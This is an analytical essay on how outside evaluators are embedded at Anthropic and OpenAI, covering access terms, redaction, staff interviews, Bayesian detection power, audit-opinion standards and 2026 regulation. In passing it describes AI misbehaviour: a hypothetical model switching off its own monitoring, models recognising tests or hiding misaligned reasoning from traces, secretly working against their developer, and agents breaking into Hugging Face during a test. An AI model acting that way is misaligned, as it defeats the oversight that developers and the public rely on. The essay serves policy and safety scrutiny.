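In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

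By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not reflect all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information as usual, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

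Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI's denial is compatible with a clause like that. A developer with this veto can control much of what an embedded evaluator publishes without approving the full text, because nearly all of the evaluator's evidence is confidential.

### What the companies agreed

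On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were working inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

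The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic worries evaluators could leak details of its architecture because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, if the stakes justify it. The stakes sometimes will, since METR used architectural details in its assessment of four developers to judge how much a model could reason without leaving a trace.

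METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. New partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and do the work.

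OpenAI announced four separate arrangements on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. It will check four claims: that training did not reward this behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

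Goodfire will analyse models' internal states during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That description seems fair, and such work can make models safer, but it gives the public little reason to count Goodfire as a check on OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
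|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Length | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Open | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams use | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models with reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Internal states of models in training |
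| Closed | Customer data, privileged legal material, architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates, plus items OpenAI withholds for technical, security or commercial reasons | Other training runs, in the first phase | Anything further, unless OpenAI grants a request | Unclear |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague, outside the closed categories | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may propose others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
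| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Unclear |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to dispute them | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions | Unclear | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Unclear |
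| Disputes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | Unclear |

None of the reported terms includes a cooling-off rule, which would temporarily stop evaluators from working at a rival or taking a job with the developer they had just assessed. Anthropic relies instead on an information barrier, and according to Clubic, even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A barrier is more practical than a cooling-off rule, since a field with a few hundred specialists can't easily spare any of them for six months. But it presumably prevents METR's teams at Anthropic and OpenAI from comparing what they find, and it doesn't address job offers, which were an issue in METR's October review.

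### Approval and redaction

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds 40 transcripts in which an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring, and concludes that the developer's safeguards are too weak. If the developer has the right to approve the report, it can block it or delay it until after a launch, and the public may never know the report exists. If the developer can only redact, the evaluator can still publish the conclusion, though perhaps without the transcripts.

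A right to redact becomes more like a right to approve as the categories for redaction get wider. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found those 40 transcripts, it could not publish any finding about them, however worded. This is a serious gap because models can do harm before release, as when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

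Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI to fix a problem, which may be the most urgent step, but people outside the company would still not know about it.

SecureBio's published principles say that developers may not redact unfavourable findings, but SecureBio is in Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators, who need permission to publish at all. A ban on redaction offers little protection if the company can withhold the whole review. Anthropic may not have used this power, since SecureBio did publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report. Anthropic says it will consider wider rights once SecureBio finishes its current review, which covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

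Some redactions are reasonable, for example when a passage explains how to defeat a safeguard. An evaluator can partly make up for redactions by telling readers what kind of material is missing and whether it matters. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. In its report on four developers, METR stated that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is useful, but a developer could still have removed something embarrassing that had no bearing on those conclusions.

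A case from August suggests how much an evaluator's freedom to comment can matter. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

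Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so a rule against false statements wouldn't have helped. Readers learned how close the estimate was to two, and how unsure Anthropic was, because METR could describe the private version. They still can't check METR's calculation without the underlying figures, which is Brinsa's main complaint.

### What employees tell an evaluator

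Many facts about a company's safety work are easier to learn from a conversation than from a file. An engineer might mention over lunch that her team stopped a test early because the results looked bad. Apollo may publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

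Attestation has a legitimate purpose, because the engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and it would be unfair to the company to report her guess as fact. But to get the attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and on a small team that may be enough to identify the engineer. Others may then keep quiet. If OpenAI declines to attest, readers learn there was a disagreement, but they can't tell whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI was hiding something.

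Apollo could avoid this by finding documents that prove the point. But according to NPR, none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. The engineer's team may well have discussed the cancelled test there. Without those messages, Apollo depends more on attestation.

If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. The employees with the most worrying information are probably the least willing to talk on those terms. In its 14 October proposal, METR asks developers to allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters. A workable compromise would let an evaluator hear an employee in private, then ask the company to confirm or correct the claim along with several others, so that the company can't easily trace any claim to the person who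 made it.

### Saying what was out of reach

Apollo's two reports will list the questions it could not assess. Transluce goes further and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Such a list reveals no trade secrets, so a developer has little good reason to object to it. It may also make the developer more willing to grant access, because managers know that any refusal will appear in the report.

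An evaluator can only list the gaps it knows about. If OpenAI kept a second set of test results and nobody told Transluce, Transluce couldn't ask for it or report that it was missing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, gave this reason for interviewing employees: "They help you find your blind spots."

### Is it employee-level access?

The September letter from the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to give embedded evaluators the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff have for comparable risk assessments. It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. It allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

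Anthropic's terms come close to this. Their exceptions for architecture and legal advice both go beyond what the letter allows, but the one for legal advice is easy to defend, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep it from an opponent in court.

OpenAI's terms are much further from the letter, and from Altman's own promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can approve individual members of the research teams in many cases, and has set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices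 and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Embedded evaluators still get considerable access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, as well as the reasoning traces and rewards from reinforcement learning runs where they exist. It can also query versions of a model saved partway through training. Few outsiders have had such material, which is well suited to investigating Apollo's question of whether training rewarded subversion. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. The letter calls for several embedded organisations. OpenAI has four, while Anthropic has only METR at its highest tier.

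In response to the criticism, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a set process to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI connected the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

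These are fair reasons to start with a pilot, and they may satisfy the accord. They don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of access comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, since the letter had set out minimum conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had announced its terms in October. OpenAI could reasonably say it needs time to arrange wider access safely, but then it should say when the promised access will begin.

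### Publication and retaliation

The letter asks companies to limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators communicate with the board without a filter, and allow the release of findings and evidence. It says redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's system of narrow, preset categories fits this fairly well, but its reported terms include no time limit. Without one, a developer can delay an awkward report by reviewing it slowly.

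Transluce's right to take a dispute to the board committee meets the letter's condition about boards. However, Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, which clearly fails the condition on releasing findings. Apollo's terms are also looser than the letter's conditions, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence without showing that a critical interest is at stake.

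The letter also calls for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The reported terms at both companies include neither. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it could lose its access. Its first assessment starts in early December and lasts six weeks. It hopes to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the terms. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the second assessment. OpenAI could have removed that pressure by committing to both assessments at once.

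### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

The letter's clause on retaliation protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He does not say whether he thinks the dismissals were justified.

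One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that during that week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in what they could examine. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. If his account is right, he was questioning the company's policy shortly before he lost his job, but the timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI dismissed him for it, since he could also have broken a confidentiality rule.

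All three think the November terms are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have an obvious grievance against the company, but they also know its internal systems better than most of its critics do.

As thezvi notes, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from helping the assessors. Someone who wants to tell Apollo about a cancelled test must now guess whether the company will treat that as cooperation or a leak. OpenAI could reduce the fear of punishment with a written rule about what employees may share and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues, with a few named exceptions, is at least clear enough to follow.

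### Testing without an invitation

Uninvited researchers can still test a released model through an ordinary account. They choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's redactions. But a developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to bypass safeguards that safety researchers may need to make. The developer can close their accounts or sue them. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

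A legal safe harbour protects researchers from legal action if they test in good faith and follow stated conditions. It can be a promise by the developer or a rule in law. The conditions might require researchers to avoid other people's data, report dangerous flaws privately, and give the developer a set time to repair a flaw before they publish. Researchers also need protection from account closures, which can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit.

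Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and because the policy was written for security flaws, it's less clear that it protects someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm or lies to its users.

A safe harbour can still let the developer block dangerous answers, and anyone who uses a jailbreak to attack a real target has broken its conditions. It is harder to decide who acted in good faith, since developers can object that criminals would claim to be researchers too. If the developer decides, it can protect friendly researchers and threaten the rest, so an outside body should rule on disputed cases.

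A safe harbour can't replace embedded evaluation because it doesn't provide reasoning traces, training records or unreleased models. The signatories of the September letter want wider access for independent researchers as well. But an uninvited researcher could try to break the released version of a model after an invited evaluator had tested only an earlier one. With GPT-5.5, AISI could not properly test the final safeguards, but anyone with an account and legal protection could have tried.

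## What does a clean report show when conditions were poor?

An evaluator that reports no danger may have looked hard and found nothing, or may have had no real chance to look. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic then went back and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap may not have led to any harm, but whatever passed through it raised no alarm, so the lack of alarms was weaker evidence of safety than Anthropic had thought.

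How much a clean report shows depends on the evaluation's detection power, the probability that it finds a dangerous property if the model has it. Short deadlines and shallow access lower detection power.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability, called the prior, when new evidence arrives. Suppose the prior probability that a new model is dangerous is 10%, so that out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Suppose also that the evaluator has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly reports danger in 5% of the safe models. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the true ones for frontier models.

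Suppose the detection power is 90% under good conditions. The evaluator catches 90 of the dangerous models and clears the other 10. It wrongly flags 45 of the safe models and clears 855. Of the 865 clean reports, 10 are about dangerous models, so a clean report lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 1.2%.

If less time and access reduce the evaluator's detection power to 20%, it clears 80 dangerous models and the same 855 safe ones. The probability of danger after a clean report is then 80 in 935, or about 8.6%. This is barely below the reader's initial estimate of 10%, though the two reports may use identical words.

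If *p* is the prior, *d* the detection power and *f* the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

P(dangerous, given a clean report) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *d* equals *f*, the evaluator is as likely to clear a dangerous model as a safe one, so a clean report leaves the probability at 10%.

Repeating a weak evaluation helps much only if each evaluator's chance of missing the danger is unrelated to the others'. In that case, thirteen clean reports, each with 20% detection power, would together bring the probability down to about 1.2%. But evaluators who all lack reasoning traces will tend to miss the same things, so the later reports add very little.

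An alarm from a weak evaluation is much stronger evidence than a clean result. With 20% detection power, the evaluator flags 20 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so an alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 31%. A developer therefore can't dismiss an alarm just because the evaluator was rushed.

### When bad findings disappear

Suppose the evaluator works under good conditions but wants to be invited back, so it turns half of its bad findings into clean reports. It still detects 90 of the 100 dangerous models, but readers hear of only 45. The other 55 get clean reports, along with about 878 safe models, and the probability of danger after a clean report rises from 1.2% to about 5.9%. If the evaluator had detected only 20% of dangerous models, that probability would be about 9.3%.

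The result is quite different if the evaluator is honest but the developer vetoes publication of half of the bad reports. Readers see the same 865 clean reports as before, so each still lowers the probability of danger to 1.2%. If readers know that an evaluation took place and that only a veto could explain a missing report, the probability of danger when a report is missing is about 67%. Usually they don't know about the evaluation, or the report may just be late. So a developer that keeps a veto should at least announce each evaluation before it starts.

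The possibility of a veto can still affect the published reports if the evaluator softens a conclusion to avoid one. Readers would then be back in the first case but unable to tell that they were.

### Estimating detection power

Researchers can measure detection power by planting a problem and seeing whether anyone finds it. Anthropic has done this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR was not very impressed that human and AI auditors had found the flaws, because they were broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding them gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch a rare or sophisticated flaw. A high score on planted problems applies only to problems of roughly that kind.

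METR also recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on model organisms or on incidents that people had already identified. Such tests would make it more informative when the monitors find nothing. METR asked for more effort in collecting incidents as well, because a company that makes little effort to record them will find few.

The usual statistics don't measure the effect of poor conditions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible conflicts of interest. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. That range accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for the model recognising the test or for questions the evaluator had no time to ask. An upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from a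 count of clean runs, has the same limitation.

An evaluator should therefore add an estimate of how likely it was to find the danger. An estimate such as "perhaps one in five" would be rough, and other experts might dispute it, but a reader would learn far more from it than from a list of the tests.

### When a restriction is itself evidence

Poor conditions make a clean report uninformative, but they aren't by themselves evidence that the model is dangerous. If every developer gives every evaluator one week, readers can't tell from the time limit which models have problems.

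A restriction is evidence of danger if developers are more likely to impose it on dangerous models than on safe ones. Suppose they restrict the evaluation of 80% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. That covers 80 dangerous and 360 safe models out of the 1,000, so learning of the restriction raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 18%. A clean report from the weak evaluation then lowers it only to about 16%, which is still higher than the 10% from before the evaluation.

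A developer can restrict an evaluation to hide a problem only if it knows or suspects there is one. A company that has never tested its model for sabotage can't be hiding the results, although it may be avoiding them. Timing is often a good clue. A limit in a standard contract that predates the model can hardly be a response to what the model does. It's much more suspicious if the developer cuts off access after the evaluator asks about a strange transcript, or refuses fine-tuning after allowing it for the last two models.

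The burden and risk of granting access also matter. If access carried neither and everyone could see who refused it, developers with safe models would grant it to distinguish themselves. The remaining companies would then look worse, so the safest of them would grant it too, until only companies with something to hide still refused. Economists call this unravelling. The reasoning applies poorly to model weights, because a company with a safe model still has good reason to fear theft. It applies better to requests that carry little burden or risk, such as telling the evaluator whether an internal test took place, so an unexplained refusal to answer is a worse sign than a refusal to hand over the weights.

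Anthropic withheld its models' architecture from METR's embedded team under a general rule about trade secrets, so the decision is little evidence of danger. The company's heavy redaction of METR's November assessment is slightly harder to interpret. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of what was speeding up its research were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap", ETV Bharat reported. That reason assumes there was a speed-up worth copying, so the redactions are weak evidence of one. But METR had already openly reported the speed-up, and the redactions add almost no evidence on whether the models are dangerous.

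### How financial auditors report what they couldn't check

Auditors of company accounts have standard ways of telling readers that they couldn't get enough evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, which applies in many countries, auditors distinguish errors they found from evidence they couldn't get. They then judge whether the problem is material, meaning that it could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts, and whether it is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond particular items, if it is confined to items that make up a large part of the accounts, or if readers need to know about it to understand the accounts at all.

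| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor has enough evidence and concludes that the accounts as a whole are wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. Suppose a company appoints its auditor too late to watch the annual stock count, and the auditor has no other way to check the stock. If the stock is a modest share of the company's assets, a qualified opinion is probably enough. If the company owns little else, the auditor has to give a disclaimer.

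The standard has extra rules for restrictions imposed by the company's management. The auditor must first ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and tries to get the evidence another way. If that fails and the undetected errors could be pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise decline to give an opinion. The standard's guidance adds that such a restriction may affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. Auditors therefore treat a manager's refusal to let them into a warehouse as a possible warning sign, as well as a gap in the evidence like the one a late appointment leaves.

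AI evaluators have no such standard, but some have given what amounts to a disclaimer. In the first draft from the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions after two days. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 would support an adverse opinion on the early safeguards and a disclaimer on the final ones. Apollo Research also came close to a disclaimer when it refused to assess a model that kept mentioning the test, though the obstacle was the model's behaviour rather than a restriction by its developer.

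AI evaluators could adopt the three forms easily, but it would be harder to adopt the auditors' idea of sufficient evidence, which rests on long practice with stock counts and bank confirmations. Two competent AI evaluators could easily disagree about whether three weeks of tests were enough for an opinion. Even so, an evaluator that had no real chance to find a danger could write "we express no opinion" instead of "we found no evidence of danger", and fewer readers would mistake the result for reassurance.

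### The AI Assurance Levels

An opinion gives the auditor's conclusion, and a level of assurance indicates how much confidence readers should place in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice in AI as of January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues were writing. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.

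AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at company-wide risks, such as those from using unreleased models internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At these levels, auditors would take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want developers to pilot methods for both levels, and governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research to make them practical.

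So every clean report anyone can issue today depends on the assumption that the developer is not seriously deceiving the evaluator. That is often reasonable, but a reader who doubts it should lower their estimate of the evaluation's detection power accordingly. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse when an important assumption stops being true.

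### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can express confidence without issuing a formal opinion. METR usually separates two questions that a single verdict would merge: whether it agrees with the conclusion, and whether the report's evidence supports it.

In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It graded its objections by whether they could change that conclusion. The final review listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning trace. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and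 partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

The review also shows how much a follow-up question can matter. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure could have taught the model to keep misaligned thoughts out of them. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator with time for only one round of questions would have relied on the first answer. METR still couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

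In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It doubted the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for misaligned behaviour, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR (2026) used Anthropic's material, its own measurements of the model and early results from unreleased tests. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Using that evidence was sensible, but such evidence isn't available when deciding whether to release a model.

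The sharpest criticism was in the May review. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. METR found that this section of the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it was small and had crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

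METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. After Anthropic proposed changes to the section, METR wrote a second version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which kept the finding that the support was inadequate. In Bayesian terms, the other evidence had raised the probability of the conclusion, while Anthropic's section had hardly changed it.

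Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The section on misalignment makes eight main claims and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but had little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic had missed or left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR's response to Anthropic's risk reporting as questioning the methodology while affirming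 that the risk is low.

METR had far more evidence for its November verdict on automated research, which was that the risk was low but the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. The evidence included 11 weeks of internal data. However, one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. In the companion assessment, METR says it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know fairly well what METR concluded and what evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

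In the earlier reviews, METR agreed largely because of what the models couldn't yet do, and that reason is getting weaker. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is noted that it did so with less conviction than before, because the models had outgrown the company's best task-based tests. A test that every new model passes can't show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, so later reviews will have to rely more on evidence about how the models behave, where detection power is hardest to estimate.

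## Who has to prove what under the rules of 2026?

The EU's Code of Practice, an Illinois law, two California laws and a bill in the US Congress all set conditions for outside reviewers. None of them requires the developer to prove its model is safe if a clean report came from an evaluation that was rushed or otherwise done under poor conditions. The usual consequence is a fine, a note in the report or action against the reviewer. US medicines law is much stricter, because the regulator must refuse a drug if the maker's tests were inadequate.

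| | Must there be an outside evaluation? | Main conditions | If the conditions are not met | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for the most capable models | Qualified, independent evaluators with appropriate access and enough time | The developer should allow a wider safety margin, and the Commission can investigate | The developer must judge the risk acceptable before release |
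| Illinois | A yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | No financial ties, and access to the necessary materials | Possible fine | The state must prove a violation |
| California | No | Auditors must be competent and independent | The auditor can lose its official status | Anyone who sues must prove their case |
| FRONTIER bill | A yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Licensed assessors with access to records, staff and systems | Daily fines, and disclosure of any limits on access | The government must justify an emergency order |
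| US medicines law | The maker runs trials and the regulator reviews them | Adequate tests | Refusal | The maker must show the drug is safe and effective |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act already contains a rebuttable presumption against developers, though a poor evaluation doesn't trigger it. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has the high-impact capabilities that bring the strictest duties. To rebut the presumption, the developer has to convince the Commission that its model is an exception. A developer that fails can still sell the model but has to meet those duties.

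Those rules require the developer to evaluate the model, but the Act itself allows the developer's own staff to do it. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories may continue developing or release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria, with measurable tiers of risk. They must also add a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and for the chance that users will get around the safeguards.

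This comes closer than the American AI rules to counting poor evaluation conditions against the developer. Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that can guide a novice through six of the ten steps in making a pathogen, and an evaluation finds that its new model manages four. If the evaluators had a month and full access, a safety margin of one step might be enough, and the developer could release the model. If they had a week and couldn't fine-tune the model, it might well have managed two more steps with better elicitation, so the developer should hold it back.

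The developer sets the margin and makes the decision. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. A developer that allows too small a margin will face consequences only if officials notice and object.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order a recall. Developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. If the information a developer provides isn't good enough, the Act lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So if a developer gave its chosen evaluator too little time, the Commission can order a second evaluation and fine the developer for refusing it.

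The Code also protects outside researchers after a model is released. Signatories may not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. They also may not train models on the evaluators' questions and answers without consent. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days. These protections give independent researchers much of the safe harbour they want, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

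### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly outside audit from 2028. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, then hire an auditor to check whether it has followed the framework and the Act's disclosure rules. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is any good, or whether a model is safe. For example, if a framework allows outside testers two days with each new model and they get those two days, the auditor can report full compliance.

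Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from transparency to verification. This description is accurate for the developer's promises, which an outsider will now check, but the developer still writes those promises.

The conditions for the audit resemble parts of AEF-1. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so it can still replace one it finds too strict. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, but it can forbid note-taking and make the auditor read everything on its premises. The Act sets no minimum time for the audit and doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff.

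Employees get some protection if they report dangers to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. The auditor who checks the company's records isn't on that list, so an engineer who knows about a cancelled test would be safer telling the attorney general than the auditor.

The audit report must describe the methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, but the Act doesn't require a list of what the developer withheld. A careful reader could sometimes use the list of what the auditor saw to work out what was missing.

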